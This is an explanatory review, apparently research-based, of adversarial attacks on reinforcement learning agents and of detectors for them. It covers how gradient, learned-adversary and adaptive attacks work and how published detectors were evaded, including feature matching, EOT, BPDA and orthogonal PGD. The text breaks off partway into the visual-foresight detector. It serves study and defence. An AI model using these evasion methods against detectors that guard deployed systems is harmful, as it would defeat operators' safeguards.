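# Do detectors of adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents keep their accuracy against stronger and newer attacks?

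## How attacks on reinforcement learning agents are made and detected, and how detection is scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Agents play video games, keep simulated robots upright and steer simulated cars. Researchers have documented since 2017 that an attacker can ruin an agent's performance by making small, deliberate changes to its input. A detector of adversarial attacks is a second program that runs alongside the agent and raises an alarm when a measurement of the inputs, or of the agent's reaction to them, passes a set limit.

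Most detectors have high published accuracy against the attacks that were available to their designers. But attackers can use a method newer than the detector, or study the detector and design an attack to evade it. Nearly all tests of detectors against such attacks have used video games, robot simulators and driving simulators, and the results may not carry over to machines in real use.

### The agent and the attack

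In Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, the state is the full situation inside the game at one moment, including the positions of the ball and paddles, the ball's speed and the score. The agent receives only an observation of the state. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave their agents the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to shades of grey between 0 and 1. A single image would not show which way the ball is moving. An action is a move of the joystick. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper behind the standard software for Atari agents, lists 18 actions and typically takes the reward at each step from the change in the score. In Pong, a point won is worth +1 and a point lost −1, so the total reward for a match to 21 is between −21 and +21.

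An agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a when the agent receives observation s. In modern agents, a neural network computes the policy. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less by a discount factor γ just under 1. The deep Q-network (DQN), a widely used design, estimates the total reward that will follow each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

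An observation attack changes what the agent receives and leaves the game itself alone. The agent under attack is the victim agent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put this situation into mathematical form. In the usual case, where a norm limits the size of the change, it reads:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad \|\nu(s_t)-s_t\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

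Here ν is the attacker's alteration, p is the rule for how the environment moves from one state to the next, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Like most of the literature, the formula also uses s for the observation. Under the most common norm, ℓ∞, the budget limits the change to each number separately, so with ε = 0.01, no pixel can shift by more than 1% of the range from black to white. In the last part of the formula, the next state follows from the true state, so the ball flies on as before and only the agent's view of it is wrong.

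The attacker can therefore do damage only through the victim's actions, and a perturbation that leaves the action probabilities unchanged does not reduce the victim's expected reward. Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss in expected reward is at most a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities that any permitted perturbation can cause. With γ = 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest single reward. No policy can lose more than 200 times that reward in total, so the bound is informative only when the probabilities shift by less than about one percentage point.

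*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policies. Where several agents share an environment, an attacker can also train one agent to behave in ways that make another fail, which is called an adversarial policy. This attack alters no pixels, so the victim's observations of its opponent are accurate.

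### How the attacks grew stronger

The oldest yardstick is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues devised for image classifiers in 2014. The gradient of a cost function with respect to an image gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the cost. FGSM computes the gradient once and moves each pixel by the full budget in that direction:

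$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

J is the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct answer. A game screen has no correct answer, so Huang and colleagues used the action the victim's policy ranked highest as y and pushed the policy away from it. They attacked agents trained with three learning algorithms in four Atari games, and in many cases a budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. An ordinary image file stores 256 shades of grey, about 0.004 apart, so saving the picture erases a change of 0.001. An attacker would have to alter the network's numerical input directly.

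FGSM treats the cost as a straight line across the whole budget. It seldom is one, and the method therefore understates how badly a network can fail, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps of size α instead, recomputes the gradient after each, and brings the result back inside the budget whenever a step has left it (the Π in the formula):

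$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} J(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made PGD a benchmark. It ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each example, found that the runs reached similar losses, and argued from this that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any gradient-based attack. Pattanaik and colleagues brought multi-step gradient attacks to reinforcement learning in 2018, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark for defences. But the 2017 argument covers only the loss J, which doesn't include a detector, so PGD can come close to the worst case for the victim's choice of action and still be easy to detect.

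FGSM and PGD fix the budget and maximise the damage. An attacker can also fix the damage and minimise the change, and Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, set the two objectives side by side in their survey. The best-known attack of the minimal-change type is the one that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017. The condition "the output must change" is awkward to optimise directly, so they replaced it with a penalty. In its common form the attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

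$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, g(x+\delta)$$

where g stays positive until some other output overtakes the original one. The attack then searches for the constant c that yields the smallest successful change. All this takes far more computation than FGSM's single step. What comes out is a perturbation just large enough to tip the decision: in Pong, the faintest smudge that turns "up" into "down". Schott and colleagues describe the results as visually indistinguishable from the originals and able to bypass many existing defences. A detector whose designers tuned it on FGSM's bolder pattern has less to go on here.

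Applied to a game, these methods usually treat each screen by itself. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call such attacks myopic because they spoil the current move without regard to where the game goes next. A stronger attacker would give up some damage now to lead the victim into a trap later. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained such an attacker with reinforcement learning, a method Sun and colleagues call SA-RL. As long as the victim's policy stays fixed, the victim and its environment together form a single environment for the attacker. The attacker's action is a perturbation, and its reward at each step is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Over many episodes (an episode is one run from start to finish), a second neural network learns which perturbations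 most reduce the victim's long-run reward, and the method clips the network's output to the budget. SA-RL doesn't need the victim's gradients, but it does need to run the victim many times.

The same 2021 paper compared the learned adversary with five other attacks on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The victims in the table learned their task with PPO, a common training algorithm, and had no defence. Each figure is the average reward over 50 episodes.

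| Robot | Budget ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic | Snooping | Largest action change | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 1464 | 2234 | 1410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 3424 | 2786 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | 4934 | 3668 | 1759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | 5761 | 1637 | 1836 | 489 | −660 |

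"Critic" is a gradient attack that uses the value estimates from the agent's own training, Robust Sarsa trains a separate estimate, and Snooping works without access to the victim's network. All attacks in the same row of the table had the same budget, but the damage varied widely. On Ant, a four-legged robot, random noise reduced the victim's reward by about 7%, which is less than the ordinary spread between episodes. The learned adversary made the robot move in the wrong direction and finish with a negative total reward. On Walker2d, the critic attack did less harm than random noise. Zhang and colleagues reported the lowest reward over several settings for the learned adversary and Robust Sarsa, so some of the learned adversary's lead may come from extra tuning. However, Robust Sarsa had the same advantage and still came second in every row.

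SA-RL is hard to use on large observations because its network must produce one number for every number in the observation, which is 111 for Ant and 28,224 for four Atari screens of 84 by 84 pixels. In 2021, Sun and colleagues addressed this with PA-AD, which divides the work between a "director" and an "actor". The director learns by reinforcement learning and chooses only the direction in which to push the victim's action probabilities, which takes at most 18 numbers in an Atari game. The actor then computes, without reinforcement learning, the perturbation within budget that pushes those probabilities furthest in the chosen direction. This requires full knowledge of the victim's network, which SA-RL does not need. Sun and colleagues proved that at least one of the strongest possible attacks always pushes as far as the budget allows, so PA-AD can ignore smaller pushes. They report that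 PA-AD did more damage than earlier attacks across the Atari games and MuJoCo robots they tried.

In 2017, FGSM was a reasonable test for an Atari detector because few other attacks were available. By 2021, a demanding test required a trained adversary such as SA-RL or PA-AD, but in 2026 those two methods are five years old. In their basic form, all five methods target only the victim agent and have no term for a detector in their objectives.

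### What detectors measure

Detection came to reinforcement learning from image classification. Schott and colleagues describe its purpose as finding altered observations and skipping them, which works only if the agent does not have to act on every observation, as it may when driving a car around a bend. Detectors differ mainly in the signal they use to identify an attack.

The simplest detectors examine one input at a time. Adversarial noise often has a texture that clean game screens lack, and a program can measure that texture without access to the agent. Because the program doesn't store earlier screens, it can't detect a false screen that closely resembles a real one from another moment of the game.

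Another group of detectors measures how the policy responds to its input. When an attacker has pushed an observation barely past the boundary between two actions, small further changes may make the action probabilities swing back and forth, or the cost function may curve differently than it does around clean observations. A 2023 method by Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, which Schott and colleagues cite, uses a quadratic approximation of the cost function.

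In games and robotics, each observation also limits what the next can be, just as a ball's position on one screen limits where it can be on the next. A detector can therefore predict the next observation from earlier ones and the agent's last action, then score how much the actual observation differs from the prediction. To evade this detector, a false observation must fit the history as well as look plausible by itself. An attacker may still manage this by starting with small changes and keeping the false observations consistent with one another.

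Checks for altered observations are of little use against an adversarial policy, because the observations are unaltered. A detector can instead monitor the other agents' behaviour and flag an opponent that moves unlike ordinary opponents.

Whatever signal a detector uses, its designers also have to choose what data to fit it to. They can train a classifier on clean and attacked examples, and it will learn to recognize the attacks in its training set, often very precisely. Or they can fit an anomaly detector to clean data only, and it will flag whatever departs from that data. This should help against new attacks, since the detector isn't fitted to any particular attack. But designers still have to choose which features it measures and where to set its alarm threshold, and if they test those choices against FGSM, the detector will be partly tuned to FGSM.

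### Thresholds, error rates and false alarms

Most detectors reduce each input to one number, the anomaly score, and flag the input when the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other for every possible threshold, and researchers often summarize it by the area under the curve. That area equals the probability that a randomly drawn attacked input scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

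A hypothetical example shows how the detection rate can collapse even if the detector doesn't change. Suppose that scores on clean screens follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an attack raises the mean score to 4 with the same spread, the detector flags 95% of attacked screens. It flags 37% if a subtler attack raises the mean to 2, and only 9% if the mean rises to 1. The false positive rate stays at 1% because it depends only on clean screens, so an operator monitoring false alarms would not notice the drop. Much of the drop is also hard to see in the area under the ROC curve, which is still 0.92 for the attack that raises the mean to 2.

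A false positive rate of 1% is high for a detector that checks every decision an agent makes. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (Sygnowski and Michalewski, 2016) describes the usual timing of an Atari agent. The console produces 60 screens a second and the agent repeats each action for four of them, so it makes 15 decisions a second, or 900 a minute. At a 1% rate, the detector raises an average of 9 false alarms a minute with no attacker present. To reduce that to one an hour, the rate has to fall to 1 in 54,000, or about 0.002%. Even if the detector raised no false alarms in testing, its designers would need about 160,000 attack-free decisions, or three hours of play, to claim that rate with 95% confidence. In practice they would need more, because neighbouring screens resemble each other.

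When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones. For example, if an attacker alters one observation in a thousand, and the detector catches 99% of the altered observations with a false positive rate of 1%, it raises about ten false alarms for every true one.

One remedy is to let evidence build up before sounding the alarm. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that keeps a running total of anomaly scores:

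$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm when } C_t \ge h$$

Here z is the score at each step, k is an allowance set somewhat above the clean average, and h is the limit. In normal play most scores fall below k, so the total keeps dropping back to zero, and a single odd screen rarely sets off the alarm. A steady attack makes the total climb. If the attack keeps the score 0.2 above the allowance and the limit is 4, the alarm comes after 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds at Atari speed.

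That delay is a drawback, because a lot can happen in 1.3 seconds of Pong. CUSUM can also miss an attacker who stays under the allowance or strikes only occasionally. Zhang et al. (2020) mention an attack by Lin et al. (2017) that perturbs only a subset of time steps. If each clean step lowers the total by 0.2 and each attacked step raises it by 1, an attacker who strikes every sixth step lets the total fall back to zero between attacks.

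Published rates can also be per observation or per episode, and the two are not comparable. If errors are roughly independent, a detector with a 1% false positive rate per observation will almost certainly raise at least one false alarm in a clean episode of 1,000 steps.

### Tuned, unaware and adaptive tests

The easiest test for a detector uses the same attack its designers tuned it on. They had examples of that attack when they chose the features and threshold, so a high score mainly confirms that the fitting worked. Testing on fresh examples of the attack can reveal whether the detector memorised its training data, but those examples still come from the same method, often with the same budget and against the same victim agent.

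A harder test uses an unaware attack that played no part in the tuning, ideally a newer one. An unaware attack, whether old or new, takes no account of the detector. Success on the tuning attack does not guarantee success on another, because two attacks that cause the same wrong action can leave different traces. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, while the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works. An attack that is stronger against the victim may be easier or harder to detect, and only an experiment can show which. PA-AD pushes the action probabilities as far as it can, which might make it more conspicuous than FGSM to a detector that measures the policy's response, while an attack that sets a trap over many steps might be less conspicuous.

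An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the detector, to harm the agent and avoid the alarm at once. If D is the anomaly score and τ the threshold, the attacker looks for an observation s′ that solves

$$\max_{s'} \;\text{harm}(s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|s'-s\|_p \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; D(s') \le \tau$$

The second constraint separates this attack from every attack described so far. An attacker unaware of the detector leaves traces that don't help the attack, because nothing in the objective penalises them, and a detector can rely on those traces for years. An equally harmful perturbation without the traces may exist within the budget, but unaware attacks may never find it because none of them searches for it. A detector can therefore pass tests against FGSM, PGD, SA-RL and PA-AD and still fail as soon as someone adds D to the objective. Even when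 a detector survives an adaptive attack, a way past it may still exist that a better search would have found.

These rates mean little without the attack impact, which is how much the attack reduces the victim's reward or how often it changes the victim's action. The budget is no substitute, as the Ant figures showed. At ε = 0.15, random noise barely changes the robot's reward, but the learned adversary makes the robot reverse course, so missing the adversary is a much worse failure. Impact matters most with adaptive attacks, because having to evade the detector limits what the attacker can do. If an attack evades detection only by becoming harmless, the defense has worked even though the detection rate is near zero.

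A detector can also flag most attacked observations and still fail to protect the agent. One that flags 95% of them misses one or two of the 30 in a two-second attack on an Atari agent. Huang and colleagues illustrate their attack on Pong with observations altered at single time steps, where a change too faint to be preserved in an ordinary image file was enough to make the agent miss the ball and lose the point. Whether 95% is good enough therefore depends on which observations the detector misses, which the true positive rate doesn't show. The effect of those misses can be measured by the victim's reward over whole episodes with the detector running.

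## Image-classifier detectors that failed against attacks designed for them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten of the image-classifier detectors they tested, which came from the first seven papers to propose any. Their results showed that a high detection rate can mean little if a detector hasn't been tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade it. That study and its successors led to the practice of testing detectors with adaptive attacks, which is now standard for reinforcement learning agents too.

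### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Three of the ten detectors train a second neural network to tell attacked images from clean ones. Three use principal component analysis, which breaks data into patterns ranked by how much of the variation each accounts for. Two apply other statistical tests, and two blur the image or add randomness to the network, on the assumption that this will change the network's label only for attacked images. Carlini and Wagner used MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images of ten kinds of object.

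Each detector was tested against three attackers with different amounts of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector is running, so this is an unaware attack. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and all its parameters, and mounts an adaptive attack. The third attacker knows the design but has no access to the trained detector. This attacker trains a substitute on other data, designs an adaptive attack against it and hopes that the attack also works on the original.

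Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed even against an attacker unaware of the detector, mostly because the Carlini-Wagner attack replaced FGSM. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to an image that works, so a detector's value can be measured by how much larger it forces that change to be. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector, five detectors gave no gain by this measure, three gave a slight one, and two helped only on simple images.

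Some detectors relied on a quirk of the data. One of the principal-component detectors worked on MNIST because the edges of a digit image are almost always pure black, and attacks left faint marks there. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the edges unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where images have no black border, the difference between clean and attacked images disappeared. A Pong screen has large areas of uniform colour, so attacks on it may be easy to detect for the same reason.

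The detector by Metzen and colleagues is a small network that reads the classifier's internal layers. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on CIFAR-10 it caught 99% of simple attacks, meaning FGSM and JSMA, an early attack that changes only a few pixels. Against the unaware Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. For the adaptive attack, they merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class for "attacked":

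$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{for the } N \text{ ordinary classes} \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{for class } N+1 \end{cases}$$

Here Z_F is the classifier's score for a class before conversion to a probability (a logit), and Z_D is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector raises the alarm. A positive Z_D gives the extra class the highest score. An attack that gives a wrong ordinary class the highest score therefore fools the classifier and avoids the alarm, and the standard Carlini-Wagner attack can run on G without modification. This attack defeated the detector completely. The average change to the image grew by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227 in Euclidean distance, but people still could not tell the images from the originals.

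Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector resisted attack best. It runs the classifier many times (30 in these tests), each time with a different random part of the network switched off, and flags the input if the answers vary too much. On MNIST, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA attacks with a false positive rate below 1%. For Carlini-Wagner attacks that didn't account for the detector, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

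Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack used the same merging method, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial inputs. The detector's score varied too widely for the optimiser to balance it against the other terms in the objective. Carlini and Wagner therefore dropped the score and searched for one perturbation that fooled a set of networks, each with different parts switched off. The detector measures how much the networks' answers vary, so it misses an input that gets the same wrong answer from all of them. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

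Evading the detector required larger changes to the images. On MNIST the average distance from the original image rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, but the changes stayed invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

### How to design an adaptive attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tightened the definition of an adaptive attack to one that the attacker constructs after the designers have completely specified the defence. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker can adapt the attack again. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with some adaptive test, but the tests were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences,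 several of them detectors, and got past all of them, though almost all had passed adaptive tests by their own designers.

In their method, the attacker first reads the defence's paper and code to find out what the defence relies on. The attacker then writes a single loss that captures this, keeps it as simple as possible, and optimises it, usually by gradient descent. If the attack fails, the attacker looks for the reason and revises the loss. Above all, the loss must be consistent, so that a higher value always means a stronger attack. Many of the defence designers' own attacks failed this requirement because they added up competing terms or rewarded changes that did nothing to evade the defence.

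A detector that Roth and colleagues published in 2019 shows the steps well. It adds random noise δ to an image and watches how much of the predicted class's lead over another class disappears. If y is the predicted class, i another class and z the logits, the score is

$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

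An attacked image scores too high for one of two reasons. PGD makes the classifier far more confident than it is about natural images, which makes s₂ large. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the boundary between two classes, where a little noise changes the answer back, which makes s₁ large. But the classifier is moderately confident about natural images and keeps its answer under noise, and nothing prevents an attacker from producing an image that the classifier treats the same way.

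Tramèr and colleagues did this by feature matching. In its general form, the attacker picks a clean image from another class and perturbs the original until some inner layer of the network responds to it as it does to the clean one. In this case they matched the logits, by minimising

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where x_t is the clean image. The formula has no term for the detector, but an image with ordinary logits gets an ordinary s₂. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Feature matching fooled the classifier every time and cut detection to 17%. A slower version of the detector, with ten sources of noise, caught only 10%.

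To remove the rest, the attackers had to deal with the detector's randomness. A gradient computed under one draw of noise may be useless under the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages the gradient over many draws:

$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{\nabla_x L(x;\omega_1) + \dots + \nabla_x L(x;\omega_n)}{n}$$

Here L is the attacker's loss, each ω is one draw of the defence's randomness, and the attack follows the average gradient ḡ. Adding EOT to the matching loss reduced detection to 0%, lower than the false positive rate. Roth and colleagues had also tried EOT, but they combined it with PGD's usual objective, which was the wrong loss because it still produced overconfident predictions.

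Other defences contain a step that has no useful gradient. Rounding pixel values, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere because the output changes in jumps. *Obfuscated Gradients* introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack such defences. The attacker uses the real step to compute the network's output, then replaces it with a smooth function that has similar output to compute the gradient. For rounding, or for a filter that cleans up an image, the substitute can simply return its input. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA works only for steps that are nearly smooth already.

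When a detector is difficult to attack using gradients, a simple search may work instead. Hu and colleagues' 2019 detector applies two conflicting tests. The classifier's predictions must stay steady when noise is added to the image, but an ordinary attack must be able to change them in a few steps. A natural image passes both. Hu and colleagues had tested the detector with an attack that optimized a loss with four terms. Tramèr and colleagues instead blended a highly confident adversarial image with the original, using binary search to adjust the mix until it passed both tests. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced both the classifier's accuracy and the detector's detection rate to 0%.

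No two of these attacks are quite alike, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that designing them cannot be automated. AutoAttack, the leading automated tool at the time, cannot run directly on many of the defences they studied, including detectors. If a new detector withstands an adaptive attack copied from an earlier paper, that is therefore weak evidence of its robustness, because the attack targets a different detector's weakness.

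### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a reason to doubt strong claims about detectors that doesn't depend on their particular designs. He proved that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size ε can build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, with at least the same accuracy.

"Robust" has a strict meaning in this proof. The detector and its classifier form one system, which either names a class or rejects the image. The system is robust on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Now suppose that an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, to x̂. The new classifier first runs the system on x̂. If the system names a class, the classifier gives the same answer, which must be correct because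 x̂ lies within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts. It will find at least one, because x itself is in that range and the system accepts it. The search may turn up some other image x′ instead, but

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so the label of x′ is correct as well. Error-correcting codes obey the same rule: a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

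Nobody could run this classifier, because it would have to search too many images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can move up to four levels of brightness either way, there are up to 9 to the power 3,072 images to search. But Tramèr points out that the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and evidence so far suggests that robust classifiers are limited by a shortage of data rather than of computing power. If so, when a detector's claimed accuracy implies a far better classifier than anyone has built, either the detector is a huge breakthrough or the claim is wrong.

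Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way. Miller and colleagues' detector, for example, implies a classifier with 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of Euclidean size 1.45, while the best real classifier reached 30%. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier much better than the best then known, and none of their papers mentioned this. Most of the 12 had been tested only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated the results as if they held for the worst case, as readers tend to do.

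The check can give reason to doubt a detector, but it can't show that a detector withstands attacks. Roth and colleagues' detector was one of the two that passed, even though a feature-matching attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero. It passed because its claimed performance implied only 66% accuracy, below the best classifier's 79%.

A classifier robust to attacks of size ε/2 can also be turned into a detector robust to attacks of size ε. Detection is therefore easier than classification, but only by a factor of two in attack size. Results for certified defences, which have mathematical guarantees, fit this well. The best certified classifier Tramèr cites has 39% accuracy against attacks of size 4/255, and a certified detector reaches 37% at 8/255.

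### Training detectors on adaptive attacks

An obvious response to adaptive attacks is to train the detector on them. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) reported that detectors trained on attacked examples could resist attackers with full access and, surprisingly, that training on weaker attacks worked better. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) make the fullest case for this approach in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. Their method, RADAR, retrains only the detector, using batches that are half clean images and half new attacks computed against the current detector.

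Lapid and colleagues used orthogonal PGD, an attack that Bryniarski and colleagues published in 2021. When an attacker adds the classifier's loss to the detector's, progress on one often undoes progress on the other. Orthogonal PGD instead tries to fool either the classifier or the detector at each step, and removes the part of the step that would affect the other. Lapid and colleagues also tested with selective PGD, a similar attack that targets only whichever of the two it has not yet fooled.

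Before retraining, six detectors tested on three image sets separated ordinary PGD attacks from clean images perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 1.00. Against orthogonal PGD, the area was 0.00 in most cases, which is far worse than chance and means the detectors almost always scored attacked images as cleaner than genuine ones. With thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate, the attack both fooled the classifier and evaded detection in 84% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the other two sets. After retraining, it did so in 1% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and 0% on the other two.

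The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Lapid and colleagues tested the detectors on the attack they had trained them on and on a close relative of it. Their attack also generally became less successful as the budget grew. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the attack was probably missing perturbations that would have worked. One cause may be its step size of 0.03, which is nearly half the main budget of 16/255 and leaves little room for fine adjustment.

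Tramèr's check supports the same conclusion. One of the retrained CIFAR-10 detectors missed no attacks, at a false positive rate of 5%, and guarded a classifier with a 6% error rate on clean images. By his formula, the detector and classifier together are at least 89% robust to perturbations of up to 16/255, which implies that a classifier with 89% accuracy at 8/255 exists. The best classifier in his survey had 79% accuracy at the smaller budget of 4/255 and 59% at 10/255. The survey's figures date from 2021, but the gap between them and the implied 89% is large.

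Training on adaptive attacks made one set of detectors somewhat robust, but less so than its designers reported. Yin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each CIFAR-10 class on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold, but then noticed that the designers' own attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes, although only the one for the predicted class matters. An attack aimed at one class at a time lowered accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another, at a false positive rate of 5%. Doubling the number of steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Even the better version was less robust than an ordinary classifier trained on PGD adversarial examples.

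Designers still often test their own detectors against adaptive attacks. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) includes orthogonal PGD among its tests, *GraphRectify* (2026) uses attacks aimed at the classifier and detector together, and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines a detector-aware test with four attacks absent from training. *USAD* (2026) gives its attacker full access to both the classifier and the detector, but the attack subtracts the detection score from the classifier's loss with no weight to balance the two. Similar objectives misled earlier designers. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends reporting how often attacks succeed, so that readers don't mistake a weak attack for a strong detector.

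Recent independent tests are easier to find for a related task, telling AI-generated images from photographs. *RAID* (2025) attacked seven such detectors with full access and found that they generally lacked robustness. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), perturbations of 3/255 or 4/255 generally reduced three detectors to chance level or below. However, these attackers have an easier task because they don't have to fool a classifier as well as the detector.

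### What changes when the target is an agent

A detector for an image classifier checks a single picture, while a detector for an agent can also use earlier observations. Feature matching can make one screen's features in the network resemble those of a natural screen, but it doesn't make that screen consistent with earlier ones. The attacker also has to choose each false observation before the next true one exists, and the next one depends partly on how the agent responds.

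That helps the defender but does not guarantee that a detector will withstand attack. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented was a 2019 detector for attacked audio that relied on temporal dependency. Tramèr's theorem holds for any measure of distance, so in principle it also applies to sequences of observations. However, the accuracies he compares against come from classifiers of single images, so he has no equivalent benchmark for sequences.

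One version of the attack on Hu and colleagues' detector took several minutes per image, while an Atari agent makes 15 decisions a second. In research tests, the game pauses while the attack is computed, so the results may overstate what an attacker could do in real time.

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes one wrong label, but a perturbation that evades the detector and changes an agent's action may do no harm. An agent that moves its Pong paddle the wrong way while the ball is travelling towards the opponent usually has time to correct the mistake. Counting changed actions can therefore make an attack look more harmful than it is. But an attacker facing an agent can wait for an observation that is easy to falsify without detection and where a wrong move loses the point, whereas Carlini and Wagner had to fool the classifier on whichever image they were given.

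## Two detectors that rely on continuity over time: frame prediction and action change

In a video game, each screen follows from the one before, and a trained agent's actions tend to follow one another in familiar patterns. An attack can disturb both. Visual foresight, a detector from 2017, compares each screen with a prediction made from earlier screens. AD3, from 2021, checks whether the agent's actions come in their usual order. The AD3 paper also tests visual foresight against attacks that the detector's designers had not tried, and two of those attacks evaded it almost completely in Pong.

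### Checking each screen against a prediction

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a neural network to predict the current screen from the previous m screens and the actions the agent took. The detector runs the agent's policy once on the received screen x and once on the predicted screen x̂, then adds up the differences in action probabilities:

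$$D_t = \sum_a \big|\pi(a\mid \hat{x}_t) - \pi(a\mid x_t)\big|, \qquad \text{alarm when } D_t > H$$

The sum is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 2 when they don't overlap. Suppose the ball in Pong is falling, and the policy would choose "down" with 90% probability on the predicted screen. If an attacker alters the received screen so that the policy chooses "up" with 90% probability, and these are the only two actions, the sum is 1.6. Small prediction errors do no harm as long as they don't change the policy's choice. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted screen, so it can keep playing.

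The attacker may have altered the earlier screens too. Lin and colleagues assumed that this would hardly affect the prediction, because the attacker designed the perturbation to fool the policy and not the predictor. The method depends on that assumption. If the predicted screen misleads the policy in the same way as the received one, D stays small.

Lin and colleagues tested the detector on DQN agents in five Atari games: Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. They trained the predictor on a million screens per game. The attacks were FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the basic iterative method, which is closely related to PGD. All three had a budget of 0.003, less than one shade of grey in an ordinary image file. Each attacked a random half of the time steps.

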